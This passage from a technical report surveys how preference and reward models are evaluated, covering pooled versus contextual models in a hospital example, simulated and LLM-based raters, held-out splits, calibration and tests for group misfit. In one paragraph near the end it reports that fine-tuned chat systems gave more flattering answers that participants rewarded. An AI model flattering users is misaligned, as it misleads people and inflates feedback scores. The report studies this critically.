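A simulation is more useful if it includes cases where the contextual model should do badly or has nothing extra to learn. The simplest case is a hospital where workload and seniority have no effect on raters' choices. The contextual model then has two unnecessary weights, each of which raises the expected log loss on new choices by about 1/(2n), where n is the number of training comparisons. With 200 comparisons, its log loss should be about 0.005 higher than the pooled model's. If its loss is consistently lower, the simulation probably has a mistake, such as test choices leaking into the training data.

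It is also possible that workload only adds noise to raters' choices. If it cuts the scale k to 1/3 and leaves preferences unchanged, a model with one adjustment for workload and one for seniority will estimate that workload lowers the score difference between the thorough and the brief answer by 0.63. An analyst could easily mistake this for a preference for brief answers. Simulating this case shows whether the planned comparisons are varied enough for a model with a separate noise term to distinguish noise from a change in preferences.

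If the hospital records the wrong workload for a random 20% of judgements, the estimated workload effect shrinks from −2.0 to −1.13. The log loss of the model with both facts rises from 0.569 to 0.637, so it loses more than half of its advantage over the pooled model.

A missing interaction is harder to notice. In the earlier variant of the example, high workload lowers the juniors' score difference by 2.0 but the seniors' by only 0.5. The additive model's accuracy is 64%, the best any model could do, but its log loss is 0.638 when 0.623 is possible.

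Average log loss can hide a model's errors on a rare group. If seniors supply 2% of the labels, leaving seniority out of the model raises the overall log loss by only 0.002, but it raises the log loss on seniors' labels by 0.093. When a simulation includes a rare group, results therefore have to be reported separately for each group.

Finally, workload may be tied to seniority. Suppose 90% of the seniors' judgements and 10% of the juniors' come from busy shifts. The workload-only model now has nearly the same log loss as the model with both facts (0.503 against 0.494), but its estimate of the workload effect, −2.75, includes much of the effect of seniority. If the hospital later evens out its shifts, the workload-only model's log loss rises to 0.610, compared with 0.593 for the same kind of model trained on balanced shifts. The model with both facts doesn't have this bias, but it needs about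 2.3 times as many comparisons to estimate the workload effect as well as it would with balanced shifts.

### Robots near a hot stove

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind to test their method for robots whose behaviour should depend on circumstances such as the heat of a stove. They built three kitchen-table tasks in which a robot arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil, and wrote seven rules for how circumstances change the importance of a feature. For example, the fuller the cup, the more its distance from a laptop matters. The true reward was a weighted sum of the adjusted features. Simulated users chose between situations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but called nearly equal ones a tie.

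The rival methods had to learn the effects of circumstances from ordinary preference questions. The team tested all the methods on ten new rewards, with six random splits of the data, and measured how often each learned reward ranked two situations correctly. With 5 to 10 preference questions about the new reward, their method did up to 15% better than the best rival. The advantage was smaller when circumstances affected all three features of a task instead of one.

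None of the baselines was a pooled model in the sense used here, because all of them took the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup as inputs. The experiment therefore compares ways of learning about context and doesn't measure how much worse a model would do if it ignored context. Some baselines also had very little training data. One split 100 training questions across 50 rewards, which left two questions for each. However, the team gave the baselines an advantage by letting them use a more flexible formula for the final reward than its own method used.

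The true reward had the same form that the new method learns, a weighted sum of adjusted features. The study with 12 real participants gives some reassurance that this form suits real people's preferences, since they rated the adjusted features as closer to their preferences than the unadjusted ones. The participants also differed from one another more than the simulated users did. Six of them had roughly the same idea of how a sharp utensil should change the robot's distance from a person, and the other six had five different ideas.

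### Tired annotators

Diana Mortágua's dissertation *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* simulates fatigue directly, though for labels that are right or wrong and not for preferences. She created three teams of 30 annotators with an average accuracy of about 75%. Each point of mood, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed an annotator's accuracy by 6%. Fatigue set in after 50 labels within two consecutive work periods and got worse with every 20 more. She tested effects of 2% and 4% for each step of fatigue.

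A program then chose an annotator for each item in five datasets. When it used mood and fatigue as well as past accuracy, the annotators labelled 36.8% more items correctly than when it used past accuracy alone, or 42.3% more with the larger fatigue effect. The accuracy of classifiers trained on these labels rose much less, by 2.5% and 3.7% respectively. Better labels made no difference to accuracy on an easy breast cancer dataset, where the classifier passed 95% from the start.

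The gain in correct labels is probably so large because a program that ignores fatigue keeps assigning work to the annotators with the best records. Even at the lower fatigue setting, an annotator who did all the work for two periods would make 408 labels and lose about 36% to fatigue, which real managers would notice.

Mortágua says the result is expected, because her program accounts for the same factors that drive the simulated annotators' mistakes. The comparison program that had the best possible information, the simulator's own rules, did only slightly better. Her results show what a hospital could gain if fatigue worked as it does in the simulation and the hospital could measure it perfectly, but they are not evidence that fatigue works that way.

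### When the simulator picks the winner

The same objection applies to the four clinician models. The choices came from a formula with one effect for workload and one for seniority, so the model that included both was bound to win. If they had come from a pooled model, the pooled model would have won. A simulation like this can show how much data a method needs, or how badly it fails when one assumption is wrong, but not whether real clinicians' preferences depend on workload.

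One partial remedy is to generate the choices in several ways, including some that match none of the competing models. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, uses three versions of its synthetic data. In the first, the rater always picks the better item, and in the second, choices follow Bradley-Terry. The third uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two items builds up over time until the rater decides, so it also generates a response time for each choice. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* departs further from the standard formula, with utilities that include squares and waves, raters who can declare ties, and contexts that influence which pairs they see. Winning under all of these conditions is stronger evidence for a method than winning only on data generated from its own formula.

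Researchers can also take the true scores from real data. Aiyer and Shao sorted the prompts in a public dataset of Chatbot Arena votes into 30 clusters and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each, so that a language model's score could vary between clusters. They then treated the fitted scores of five language models as the truth and used these scores to simulate new votes.

The experiment's design is worth copying because it varied the mix of prompts while keeping every language model's average utility the same. The correct ranking therefore never changed, so any change in performance came from the mix. The mix moved in steps from the actual one to one built to mislead the simplest method, which averages estimates capped at the largest possible difference. That method needed many more repeated votes per context as the mix got harder, while the performance of the three improved methods hardly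 changed. In a separate test on invented scores, one of the improved methods, which draws the number of repeats at random, used between 1 and 2.24 votes per context on average.

The hard mix was built as a worst case, so it is weak evidence of how often the simplest method fails in practice. The new votes also still follow the Bradley-Terry formula within each cluster, and a cluster of prompts differs from a rater's workload.

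### Language models as raters

Another option is to simulate the raters with a language model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, used 200 "digital twins", each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's answers and recorded the probability that it would prefer one response over the other, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a list of feature weights to each twin's probabilities and treated these weights as the twin's true preferences. A reward model should recover the average of the 200 lists.

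They compared the pooled model with a mixture model fitted by EM and their own method, the sign estimator. The sign estimator is also a single model for everyone, but it replaces log loss with a count of how often the model ranks a pair differently from the rater, so extreme and mild preferences count equally. If people's deviations from the average are symmetric, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so a model that follows the majority ranks the responses correctly.

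With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was about 63° for the pooled model and 41° for the sign estimator. (An angle of 0° is a perfect match, and 90° means the two are unrelated.) The practical difference was smaller, with the pooled model misranking about 12% of the pairs and the sign estimator about 8%. The mixture model beat the pooled model with two groups but got worse with three or five, either because each group had less data or because EM converged to a poor solution. It never beat the sign estimator, even though its data identified which choices came from the same twin.

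This comparison is fairer than most because the twins' preferences did not have to be symmetric. The sign estimator would still fail in the earlier hospital example, where most clinicians mildly prefer the thorough answer but a minority prefers the brief one strongly enough to make the average favour it.

For a random pair of responses, two twins' probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points on average, while the clinicians' probabilities in the hospital example differ by 20 to 64 points. When Aouad and colleagues exaggerated the differences between twins, the sign estimator's advantage grew. How much the choice of method matters therefore depends on whether the twins vary as much as the people they are based on.

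### Do synthetic raters choose as people do?

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins from the same collection in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The researchers asked the original people new questions and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
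|---|---|---|
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. Including hundreds of answers about a person in the prompt barely improved accuracy over a prompt that contained nothing about them. The correlation, which measures whether the twins differ from each other in the way the people do, improved more but remained weak. The twins also varied less than people, relied on stereotypes and were too rational. They did better at estimating averages. A whole panel of twins was about as close to the true average answer as a sample of ten people would be.

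These weaknesses are serious when comparing pooled and contextual models, because the comparison depends on how raters differ. If the twins in a panel are too alike, pooling will look safer than it is. Detailed personas may not help much. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of design preferences, found that personas with no features gave very similar preferences to detailed ones.

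Language models look much better when they are tested on agreement with people in general. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people and two language models judged which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, for 175 pairs of dialogues. Leaving out ties, the language models agreed with people 76% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. If each person picks the common favourite with the same probability, 65% agreement implies a probability of about 77%. A judge that always picked the common favourite would then agree with people about 77% of the time, close to the language models' 76%. The language models therefore seem to be good at predicting the consensus, which a pooled model already captures. They called ties in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs, whereas people did so in 22% of their ratings.

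Results are less encouraging in tests where the persona should matter, though these tests are small. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that language models playing a given user agreed with human judges 90% of the time on ordinary prompts and 50% of the time on prompts rewritten for that user. The human judges agreed with each other on only 40% of the rewritten prompts, so it isn't clear that those prompts had a right answer.

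Synthetic raters may not need to choose much as people do for the trained system to be good. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the usual synthetic labels with a crowd's labels on three tasks in which a simulated body learns to stand, walk or run. The trained systems could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels didn't agree closely. Human labels gave better performance early in training, and synthetic labels gave better performance at the end. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that synthetic labels are good enough for developing methods. But walking has a fairly obvious goal, whereas at the hospital it's unclear whose goal the system should learn.

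### Simulated hospital staff

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the hospital example in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. They had versions of the language model Qwen3.5 play a patient, a physician and an operations manager. Each role chose between ways of running an emergency department that traded shorter waits against longer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. They presented every pair of options in both orders.

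The smaller version mostly picked whichever option came first. A statistical model that always predicted the first option was right 85% to 90% of the time, depending on the role, and adding the waiting times and opening hours didn't change its accuracy. The larger version's choices depended more on the content of the options. Adding the waiting times and opening hours cut the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the choice) from 0.170 to 0.095 for the patient and from 0.213 to 0.142 for the manager, but the result for the physician was inconclusive. The larger version still picked the same option in both orders for only 29% of the pairs as the physician and 61% as the manager.

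In a second experiment, an intake worker, a provider and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic rated the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. This time the context did affect the ratings. The three roles rated overtime 1.7 to 3.0 points higher when the description of the clinic showed a session running late with a lot of projected overtime. After three rounds of discussion, the average effect fell from 2.5 points to about 1.0 when they exchanged only numbers and 1.3 when they also exchanged arguments. Before the discussion, each role gave more weight than the others to its own concern in all 12 comparisons. Afterwards, this was clearly true in three comparisons with numbers alone and in one with arguments.

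Boresta and colleagues don't claim that these roles match real patients or staff, and they had no human answers to compare them with. A hospital that wanted to use simulated clinicians would have to show them every pair in both orders and keep them from conferring. It would also need some real clinicians to judge the same pairs on both quiet and busy shifts, to check whether the simulated workload effect is roughly the right size.

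## Measuring prediction across rater groups

To find out whether clinicians' preferences depend on workload or seniority, the hospital has to test how well each model predicts real choices that were not in its training data. The meaning of the score depends on which choices the hospital holds back.

### What to hold out

If the hospital holds back comparisons at random, most clinicians will have choices in both the training and the test data. The score then shows how well the model predicts new choices by the same people. Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation. Their term for predicting the choices of people outside the training data is inter-user generalisation. A contextual model may also have to deal with a profession or a situation that the training data lack, so there are at least four possible tests:

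| What the hospital holds out | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| New pairs of answers from known clinicians | Whether the model works for the staff who supplied the labels |
| All choices by some clinicians | Whether it will work for a newly hired senior doctor |
| All choices by one group | Whether it will work for pharmacists when only doctors and nurses supplied labels |
| All choices in one context | Whether it will work in a winter surge busier than any recorded shift |

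Holding out raters is not enough if the test items also appear in training, because a model can learn from other people's ratings of those items. This could happen when Orlikowski and colleagues tested their models on new annotators, since the same texts could appear in both sets. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a stricter method that splits users and response pairs separately, each 80–20, although its "users" were GPT-4o playing PRISM participants. The stricter method leaves less usable data. If 20% of raters and 20% of pairs are held out, only 4% of all comparisons involve both a new rater and a new pair, and the 32% that mix old and new go unused.

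### How a random split leaks a rater's identity

Suppose half the clinicians choose thorough answers 80% of the time and the other half 20%, for reasons unrelated to anything on record. The hospital records each clinician's ward, seniority, age band and usual shift, and no two clinicians have the same combination. A flexible model can then learn each clinician's preference from their combination. If the choices are split at random, the model will predict about 80% of the held-out ones, and the hospital may conclude that ward and seniority shape preferences. But the model will predict only 50% of the choices made by new clinicians.

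The demographic descriptions that Orlikowski and colleagues tested revealed individual annotators' identities. The descriptions did not consistently or substantially improve predictions for combinations of attributes that many annotators shared, even when those annotators were in the training data.

Rankings can also leak information if their pairs are split between the training and test sets. If the training data show that a clinician prefers A to B and B to C, a model can easily predict that the clinician prefers A to C. The benchmark in *SynthesizeMe!* turns each PRISM user's ratings of several responses into every possible pair, so the median user has 22 pairs from five conversations. Anything unusual about a shift can also affect all the choices made during it. The hospital should therefore keep all pairs from the same ranking, and all choices from the same shift, together in either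 the training set or the test set.

### Accuracy, calibration and the worst-served group

Accuracy counts how often the chosen response gets the higher score and ignores how confident the model was. Calibration measures whether the confidence is right: when a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance, raters choose that response about 70% of the time. Analysts usually sort the predictions into bins and compute

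calibration error = sum over bins of (share of comparisons in the bin) × |average prediction − actual share of choices|

If a pooled model predicts 50% for everyone in the balanced hospital data, its calibration error is zero but its predictions are useless, so calibration means little without accuracy or log loss.

A model can also be well calibrated overall while making errors in opposite directions for different groups. On quiet shifts, the model given only the workload is right on average, but its prediction for the thorough answer is 10 points too low for juniors and 10 points too high for seniors. The hospital would have to check calibration separately for each group to detect these errors.

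Worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group. If a model gets 25% of doctors' choices wrong and 45% of pharmacists', and doctors supply 90% of the test data, the overall error is 27% and the worst-group error is 45%. Some groups' choices are harder to predict, so a high error does not always mean a bad model. In the hospital example, even a perfect model gets 38% of rested seniors' choices wrong. It is fairer to compare each group's error with the lowest error possible for that group, where developers can estimate that minimum.

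Small groups also produce unreliable scores. Suppose a model correctly predicts 35 of 50 choices by pharmacists, an accuracy of 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 57% to 83%. With 500 choices and the same accuracy, the interval would be about 66% to 74%.

These intervals assume that the choices are independent. If the 50 choices came from five pharmacists who made ten each, and results for the same pharmacist had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The interval would then run from 52% to 88%.

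Singling out the group with the lowest score makes sampling error a bigger problem. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 independent test choices, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 60% on average. The hospital might conclude that the model is less accurate for that group when the difference is due to chance.

### The ceiling set by raters themselves

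No model can predict every choice of a rater who would choose differently if asked again. If a rater repeats a share a of their choices, and the two choices on each pair are independent and equally likely to go either way as before, the best possible accuracy lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

The chatbot users repeated 68% of their choices after three days, so the ceiling on prediction accuracy for them is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if they pick their usual favourite with probability 0.8 on every pair, and 68% if they are certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Model accuracy above a person's own repeat rate is therefore not necessarily suspicious.

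This ceiling applies only to models that have no data on what changed between the two sessions. In the hospital example, the ceiling is about 60% for a model given only the clinician's identity, but a model also given the workload reaches 72%.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a different kind of ceiling, the agreement between a person's scores and their own ranking. They invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four language models without knowing which was which, scored each conversation from 0 to 100, and separately ranked the four models. The model with the highest score was also ranked first 68.8% of the time. Across all four models, Kendall's τ was 0.57, where 1 means identical orders and 0 is expected from random ranking. Without ties, that would mean the two orders agreed on about 78%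 of pairs. Participants gave both answers in the same session, so the results are better evidence of how well the two ways of asking agree than of whether preferences last.

GPT-4o did much worse when the team gave it a participant's profile and the same four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its τ was 0.22. As with the digital twins, GPT-4o did better on averages. Its combined rankings of the four models' overall popularity were almost the same as the participants'.

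### Pooled and personalised models on new people

Pooled models have been hard to beat on real preference data. The *SynthesizeMe!* benchmark has 89 test users from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. With models of 8 billion parameters, the pooled model predicted 68.3% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 64.3% on PRISM. The best of three earlier personalised methods reached 56.7% and 58.2%. Adding personas and examples of the user's past choices to the pooled model changed its accuracy to 69.7% and 62.7%, both within the margin of error.

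The comparison favours the pooled model because it trained on the full datasets, including the test users' other choices. The personalised methods trained on a smaller set, limited to users with enough data and to pairs on which language-model judges disagreed. The comparison therefore isn't a clean test on new raters, but it shows that a large amount of ordinary training data can help more than a clever way of representing the user.

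Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found a similar result with a stricter split. They trained on 1,232 PRISM users and tested on 139 others, who supplied about 15 choices each. The pooled model predicted 77.9% of held-out choices, while the personalised methods ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. The best personalised method was a modified version of the one in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and it trailed the pooled model by about as much as the reported margins of error.

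Personalisation did improve prediction on another of their datasets, where users judged summaries and differed in style preferences. The pooled model reached 73.7%, and the two best personalised methods reached 82.6% and 87.0%. Each new user supplied about 100 choices, and there were only two kinds of preference. Both conditions make it much easier to learn what a person likes.

Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model, which gives each rater personal weights on shared features, also beat a pooled model on 500 held-out raters, but these raters were synthetic. Each one liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. In a more realistic test, eight or ten existing reward models served as the raters, and each in turn was treated as the new rater. Given 50 of the new rater's choices, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.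 However, the team had first removed every pair on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, so the test concentrated on cases where personalisation could help. A reward model trained on many people's choices is also a poor substitute for one person, because it has already averaged away much of their disagreement.

### Knowing the group and knowing the individual

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared the two kinds of knowledge directly. They trained a model to predict ratings with different facts about the rater, tested it on raters outside the training data, and measured

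usable information = log loss without the facts − log loss with them

The facts could be the rater's demographics, some of the rater's earlier ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of the rater's values that a language model wrote from those ratings. Three of the large datasets contain real people's ratings, covering political opinions, hate speech and the toxicity of chatbot conversations.

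A rater's own ratings were the most useful for predicting their other ratings. Value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics added little, except in the opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive. The results on PRISM, the only dataset of chat preferences, were too noisy for firm conclusions. Predictions from value profiles were well calibrated on each dataset as a whole, but Sorensen and colleagues leave open which people the profiles represent badly.

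Groups did much better when the team formed them from raters' behaviour. The team sorted raters into a few clusters, each with one shared value profile, and assigned new raters to clusters based on their earlier ratings. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information on toxicity and 51% on political opinions. Eight clusters did about as well as giving every rater a separate profile. Clusters kept at least 20% on hate speech, so either people's views on it are more varied or the method missed the right groups.

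The clusters in the opinion survey largely separated liberals from conservatives, but the toxicity clusters cut across every recorded demographic group. Seniority at the hospital might separate clinicians with different preferences, as political affiliation did in the survey, or it might fail to, as age did for toxicity. Only a test on new clinicians would show which. Seniority has an advantage over past choices because the hospital knows it on a clinician's first day.

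Knowing who the rater is helps most where people disagree. When Orlikowski and colleagues gave their model each annotator's ID, its predicted spread of ratings moved closer to the real one, mainly on texts that annotators disagreed about. A test set full of pairs that most raters agree on will therefore make a pooled model look nearly as good as a personalised one.

### Groups and situations outside the training data

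Most reward models were trained without group information, so each group's results depend on how well the pooled scores happen to suit it. Yang tested seven reward models, and their match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that range may come from differences in the scale of the models' scores, because Yang converted the scores into probabilities, and scores that are close together become nearly equal probabilities.

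Yang's test ranked groups by how well each reward model matched their opinions in US surveys. The correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 on average. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for groups defined by citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. A developer who finds that a reward model suits one group poorly may therefore gain little by switching to another off-the-shelf model. But Yang's test is about opinions, and a model can match a group's opinions without predicting which of two chatbot answers its members would choose.

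*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to a preference expressed in the prompt. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 requests, in styles that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four versions of each request, each suited to one of the responses. For a request to define "armed robbery", one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop.

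The best of 24 models preferred the right response in 70.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The highest accuracy in picking the right response out of all four was 49.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Zhou and Li take the 49.3% as a sign that good pairwise accuracy may not carry over to choosing among several responses. But some drop is inevitable, because the right response has to beat three others. If a model judged each of those three comparisons correctly 70% of the time, independently, it would pick the right response only 34% of the time.

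Rewording a request also often changed the models' rankings. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each request. The model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions only 58% of the time. A much larger language model, asked to rank all four responses at once, was almost as accurate on pairs but gave the same order only 16% of the time. At the hospital, a contextual model with this weakness might give different answers to "busy" and "short of time".

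*RMGAP* used human raters only for a manual check of a fifth of the items, so it has no human ceiling for these scores. Because the prompt states the preference, even a pooled model could in principle score 100%. The benchmark tests how well a model uses a stated context, not whether real groups want the styles the prompts ask for.

### When better prediction does not change the output

A reward model that predicts choices more accurately may not give the hospital the better answers it wants. Rezk and colleagues tested this with researchers' abstracts and the titles they had given their own papers. Each reward model first had to tell an author's real title from another researcher's title for a similar paper. It then guided a 7-billion-parameter language model in writing new titles by adding its score for each candidate word to the language model's own probability. The last column of the table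 is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the new title shares with the real one.

| Method | Accuracy in choosing the real title | Overlap of new titles with real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Separate small network for each user | 67.3% | 45.9 |
| Personal mix of shared reward models | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Reward factorization | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
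| No reward model, but similar past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Reward models almost 20 points apart in accuracy produced titles of nearly the same quality, and so did one that was barely better than guessing. Another pooled model with 84.7% accuracy made the titles worse, at 38.9. The fifth row helps explain this. Most reward models hardly improved on the language model alone, so the better ones had little room to stand out.

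Accuracy on this test is also a doubtful measure of personal taste, because the rejected title belongs to a different paper and a model can often find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. That may be why the pooled model did so well. ROUGE-1 penalises good titles that use different words from the reference title.

Better prediction can still improve a system's output, as it did in Barreto and colleagues' simulation. They used both kinds of reward model to choose the best of up to 40 responses, and synthetic users preferred the personalised model's pick more often as the number of candidates grew. Rezk and colleagues tested only word-by-word guidance, with small reward models that had learned from complete titles but had to score unfinished ones. They considered fine-tuning a system for every user too expensive and best-of-N sampling too slow. A hospital with two levels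 of seniority and two of workload can avoid the expense of fine-tuning for each user by training one system that takes the context as part of its prompt.

The result implies that the hospital should not choose a contextual model on accuracy alone, and should never use a reward model to evaluate outputs it guided. When Rezk and colleagues did this as a check, the pooled model rated the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but the real improvement was half a point.

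Kirk and colleagues collected people's judgements of finished systems, which are better evidence. They made two of the four models in their experiment by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM choices with versions of DPO. One learned from everyone's choices together, and the other also learned a representation of each user. On a 100-point scale, participants scored the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the original model and the personalised model 5.8 points higher, so about three quarters of the gain came from training on pooled preferences. A pooled model can adapt to people to some extent without knowing who they are, because different people ask different questions.

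The fine-tuned systems also wrote longer answers, which participants tended to prefer. After an adjustment for length, the pooled version lost much of its lead over the original model, while the personalised version kept a significant lead. Both versions gave more flattering answers than the original did, and participants rewarded that too, so a high score from users does not prove that an answer is better.

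The hospital could run a similar blind test in which clinicians compare answers from a pooled and a contextual system, on both quiet and busy shifts. The number of comparisons needed depends on the size of the effect. Kirk and colleagues' participants picked the personalised model's first response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, a split of 53% to 47% when only those two are counted. Detecting a difference that small 80% of the time would take about 2,600 independent comparisons. If workload mattered as much as it does in the hospital example, clinicians would choose the answer suited to their shift 72% of the time, and the hospital would need only about 40 comparisons in which the two systems gave different answers.

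## Finding groups that a model fits badly

A low test score for pharmacists could mean that the model is wrong about them, or only that their choices are hard to predict. Group-level misfit is a narrower problem, in which the predictions for one group or context are off in a consistent direction, even if the overall fit looks good. If the hospital has recorded the group, it can look for misfit with simple arithmetic. (The r² from distributional preference learning can suggest that something hidden affects the choices, but it doesn't identify a group.)

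### Observed and predicted shares

The basic check compares the share of a group's choices that went one way with the share the model predicted:

z = (observed share − p) / √(p × (1 − p)/n)

Here p is the predicted share and n is the number of comparisons. The top of the fraction is the residual and the bottom is its standard error. If the model is right, z lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

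Suppose the hospital tests its pooled model on 100 comparisons from each of the four kinds of clinician, and the observed shares equal the true probabilities. The pooled model predicts 0.5 for everyone, so the standard error of each group's share is √(0.25/100) = 0.05.

| Clinician | Workload | Observed share choosing the thorough answer | Residual | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
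| Junior | Low | 0.818 | +0.318 | 6.4 |
| Junior | High | 0.378 | −0.122 | 2.4 |
| Senior | Low | 0.622 | +0.122 | 2.4 |
| Senior | High | 0.182 | −0.318 | 6.4 |

The four residuals add up to zero, so a check on all 400 comparisons together would find nothing wrong.

The workload-only model predicts 72% on quiet shifts and 28% on busy ones. As described earlier, its errors for juniors and seniors run in opposite directions. Its predictions for juniors are 0.098 too low. The standard error over their 200 comparisons is √(0.72 × 0.28/200) = 0.032, so the residual is about 3.1 standard errors.

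Real datasets contain many pairs with different predictions, so analysts add up the differences:

z = sum of (y − p) / √(sum of p × (1 − p))

For each comparison, y is 1 if the rater chose the longer response and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted chance that y is 1. If y instead recorded whether the rater chose the response on the left, the juniors' preference for longer responses would cancel out, because the longer response is on the left about half the time. The hospital therefore has to repeat the check for each feature it cares about, such as length, accuracy or tone.

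The check can also miss a group because it is small. With 100 comparisons and predictions near 50%, it detects a gap of 14 percentage points about 80% of the time. With 20 comparisons, the gap has to be about 31 points for the same detection rate. With 100,000 comparisons, even a gap of half a point is highly statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters as well as the number of standard errors.

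### Labels from the same person or team

Like the earlier confidence intervals, these standard errors are too small if one clinician made several of the comparisons. The factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. If 20 juniors made ten comparisons each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, as it was for the pharmacists' test choices. The standard error grows by √1.9 = 1.38, and the juniors' misfit under the workload-only model falls from 3.1 standard errors to about 2.2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 40 checks, instead of once in 500.

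Teams can have a much larger effect than individuals. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in teams of 200 who give one label each. With a correlation of 0.1 within a team, the design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so 0.1 is only an illustration. A developer with rater and team IDs could estimate it from existing data.

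Clustering is less of a problem for checks on workload than for checks on seniority. Each clinician is either junior or senior, so individual preferences add to the uncertainty about seniority. But if each clinician judges equally often on quiet and busy shifts, a lasting preference for long answers affects both equally and cancels in the difference between them. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect for that difference is 0.9, so its variance is slightly lower than with independent labels. This advantage disappears if the correlation comes from the shift itself, for example because everyone on a ward is dealing with the same emergency.

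Analysts can avoid the formula by resampling whole raters or whole shifts instead of single comparisons and measuring how much the residual varies across the resamples.

### Checking many groups

If the hospital checks 20 groups at the usual 5% level and the model fits all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% when the checks are independent. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance by dividing the 5% by the number of checks. A residual then has to reach about 3.0 standard errors to be flagged with 20 groups, and about 2.5 with four.

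The correction makes real misfit easier to miss. In the table above, it would flag the rested juniors and the busy seniors but not the other two groups, which fall just short at 2.4. Holm's version of the correction protects equally well against false alarms and misses less. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, and so on. The two weaker residuals have p-values of about 1.4%, below their thresholds of 2.5% and 5%, so Holm's method flags all four groups. For hundreds of groups, many analysts prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms.

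The count has to include every grouping that someone tried, even those dropped because they looked uninteresting. In their proposed pilot, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk require the difference in their main comparison between models to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction and, to guard against trivial findings, to exceed 0.3 standard deviations.

### Testing a specific addition to the model

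A likelihood-ratio test asks whether adding something to a model, such as seniority, improves the fit by more than chance would. The statistic is

G = 2n × (log loss of the smaller model − log loss of the larger one)

with both models fitted to the same n comparisons. For the 400 comparisons above, adding seniority to the workload-only model gives G = 2 × 400 × (0.593 − 0.569) = 19. If seniority had no effect, G would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the juniors' residual alone, because the test uses the seniors' residual as well. Dividing by the design effect of 1.9, a rough correction for clustering, still leaves a G of 10.

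The test detects only misfit that the larger model's added terms can capture. In the variant of the hospital example where high workload matters less to seniors, adding workload and seniority as separate terms greatly improves the fit, and an analyst might stop there. The test detects the remaining misfit only if the analyst also adds the product of the two, which gives a G of about 12.

In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) measured this trade-off in simulations with 30 items. They compared a targeted test, equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test, with a general test for preference cycles anywhere in the data. When the targeted test was aimed at the right cycles, it detected weak ones 71% of the time, against 37% for the general test. When the cycles were stronger but the targeted test was aimed at the wrong places, it detected a problem only 35%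 of the time, while the general test almost always did. Their data were numerical margins, such as points in a game, which contain more information than simple choices. A hospital with a good guess about which groups differ should test that guess, but also run a check that doesn't depend on it.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

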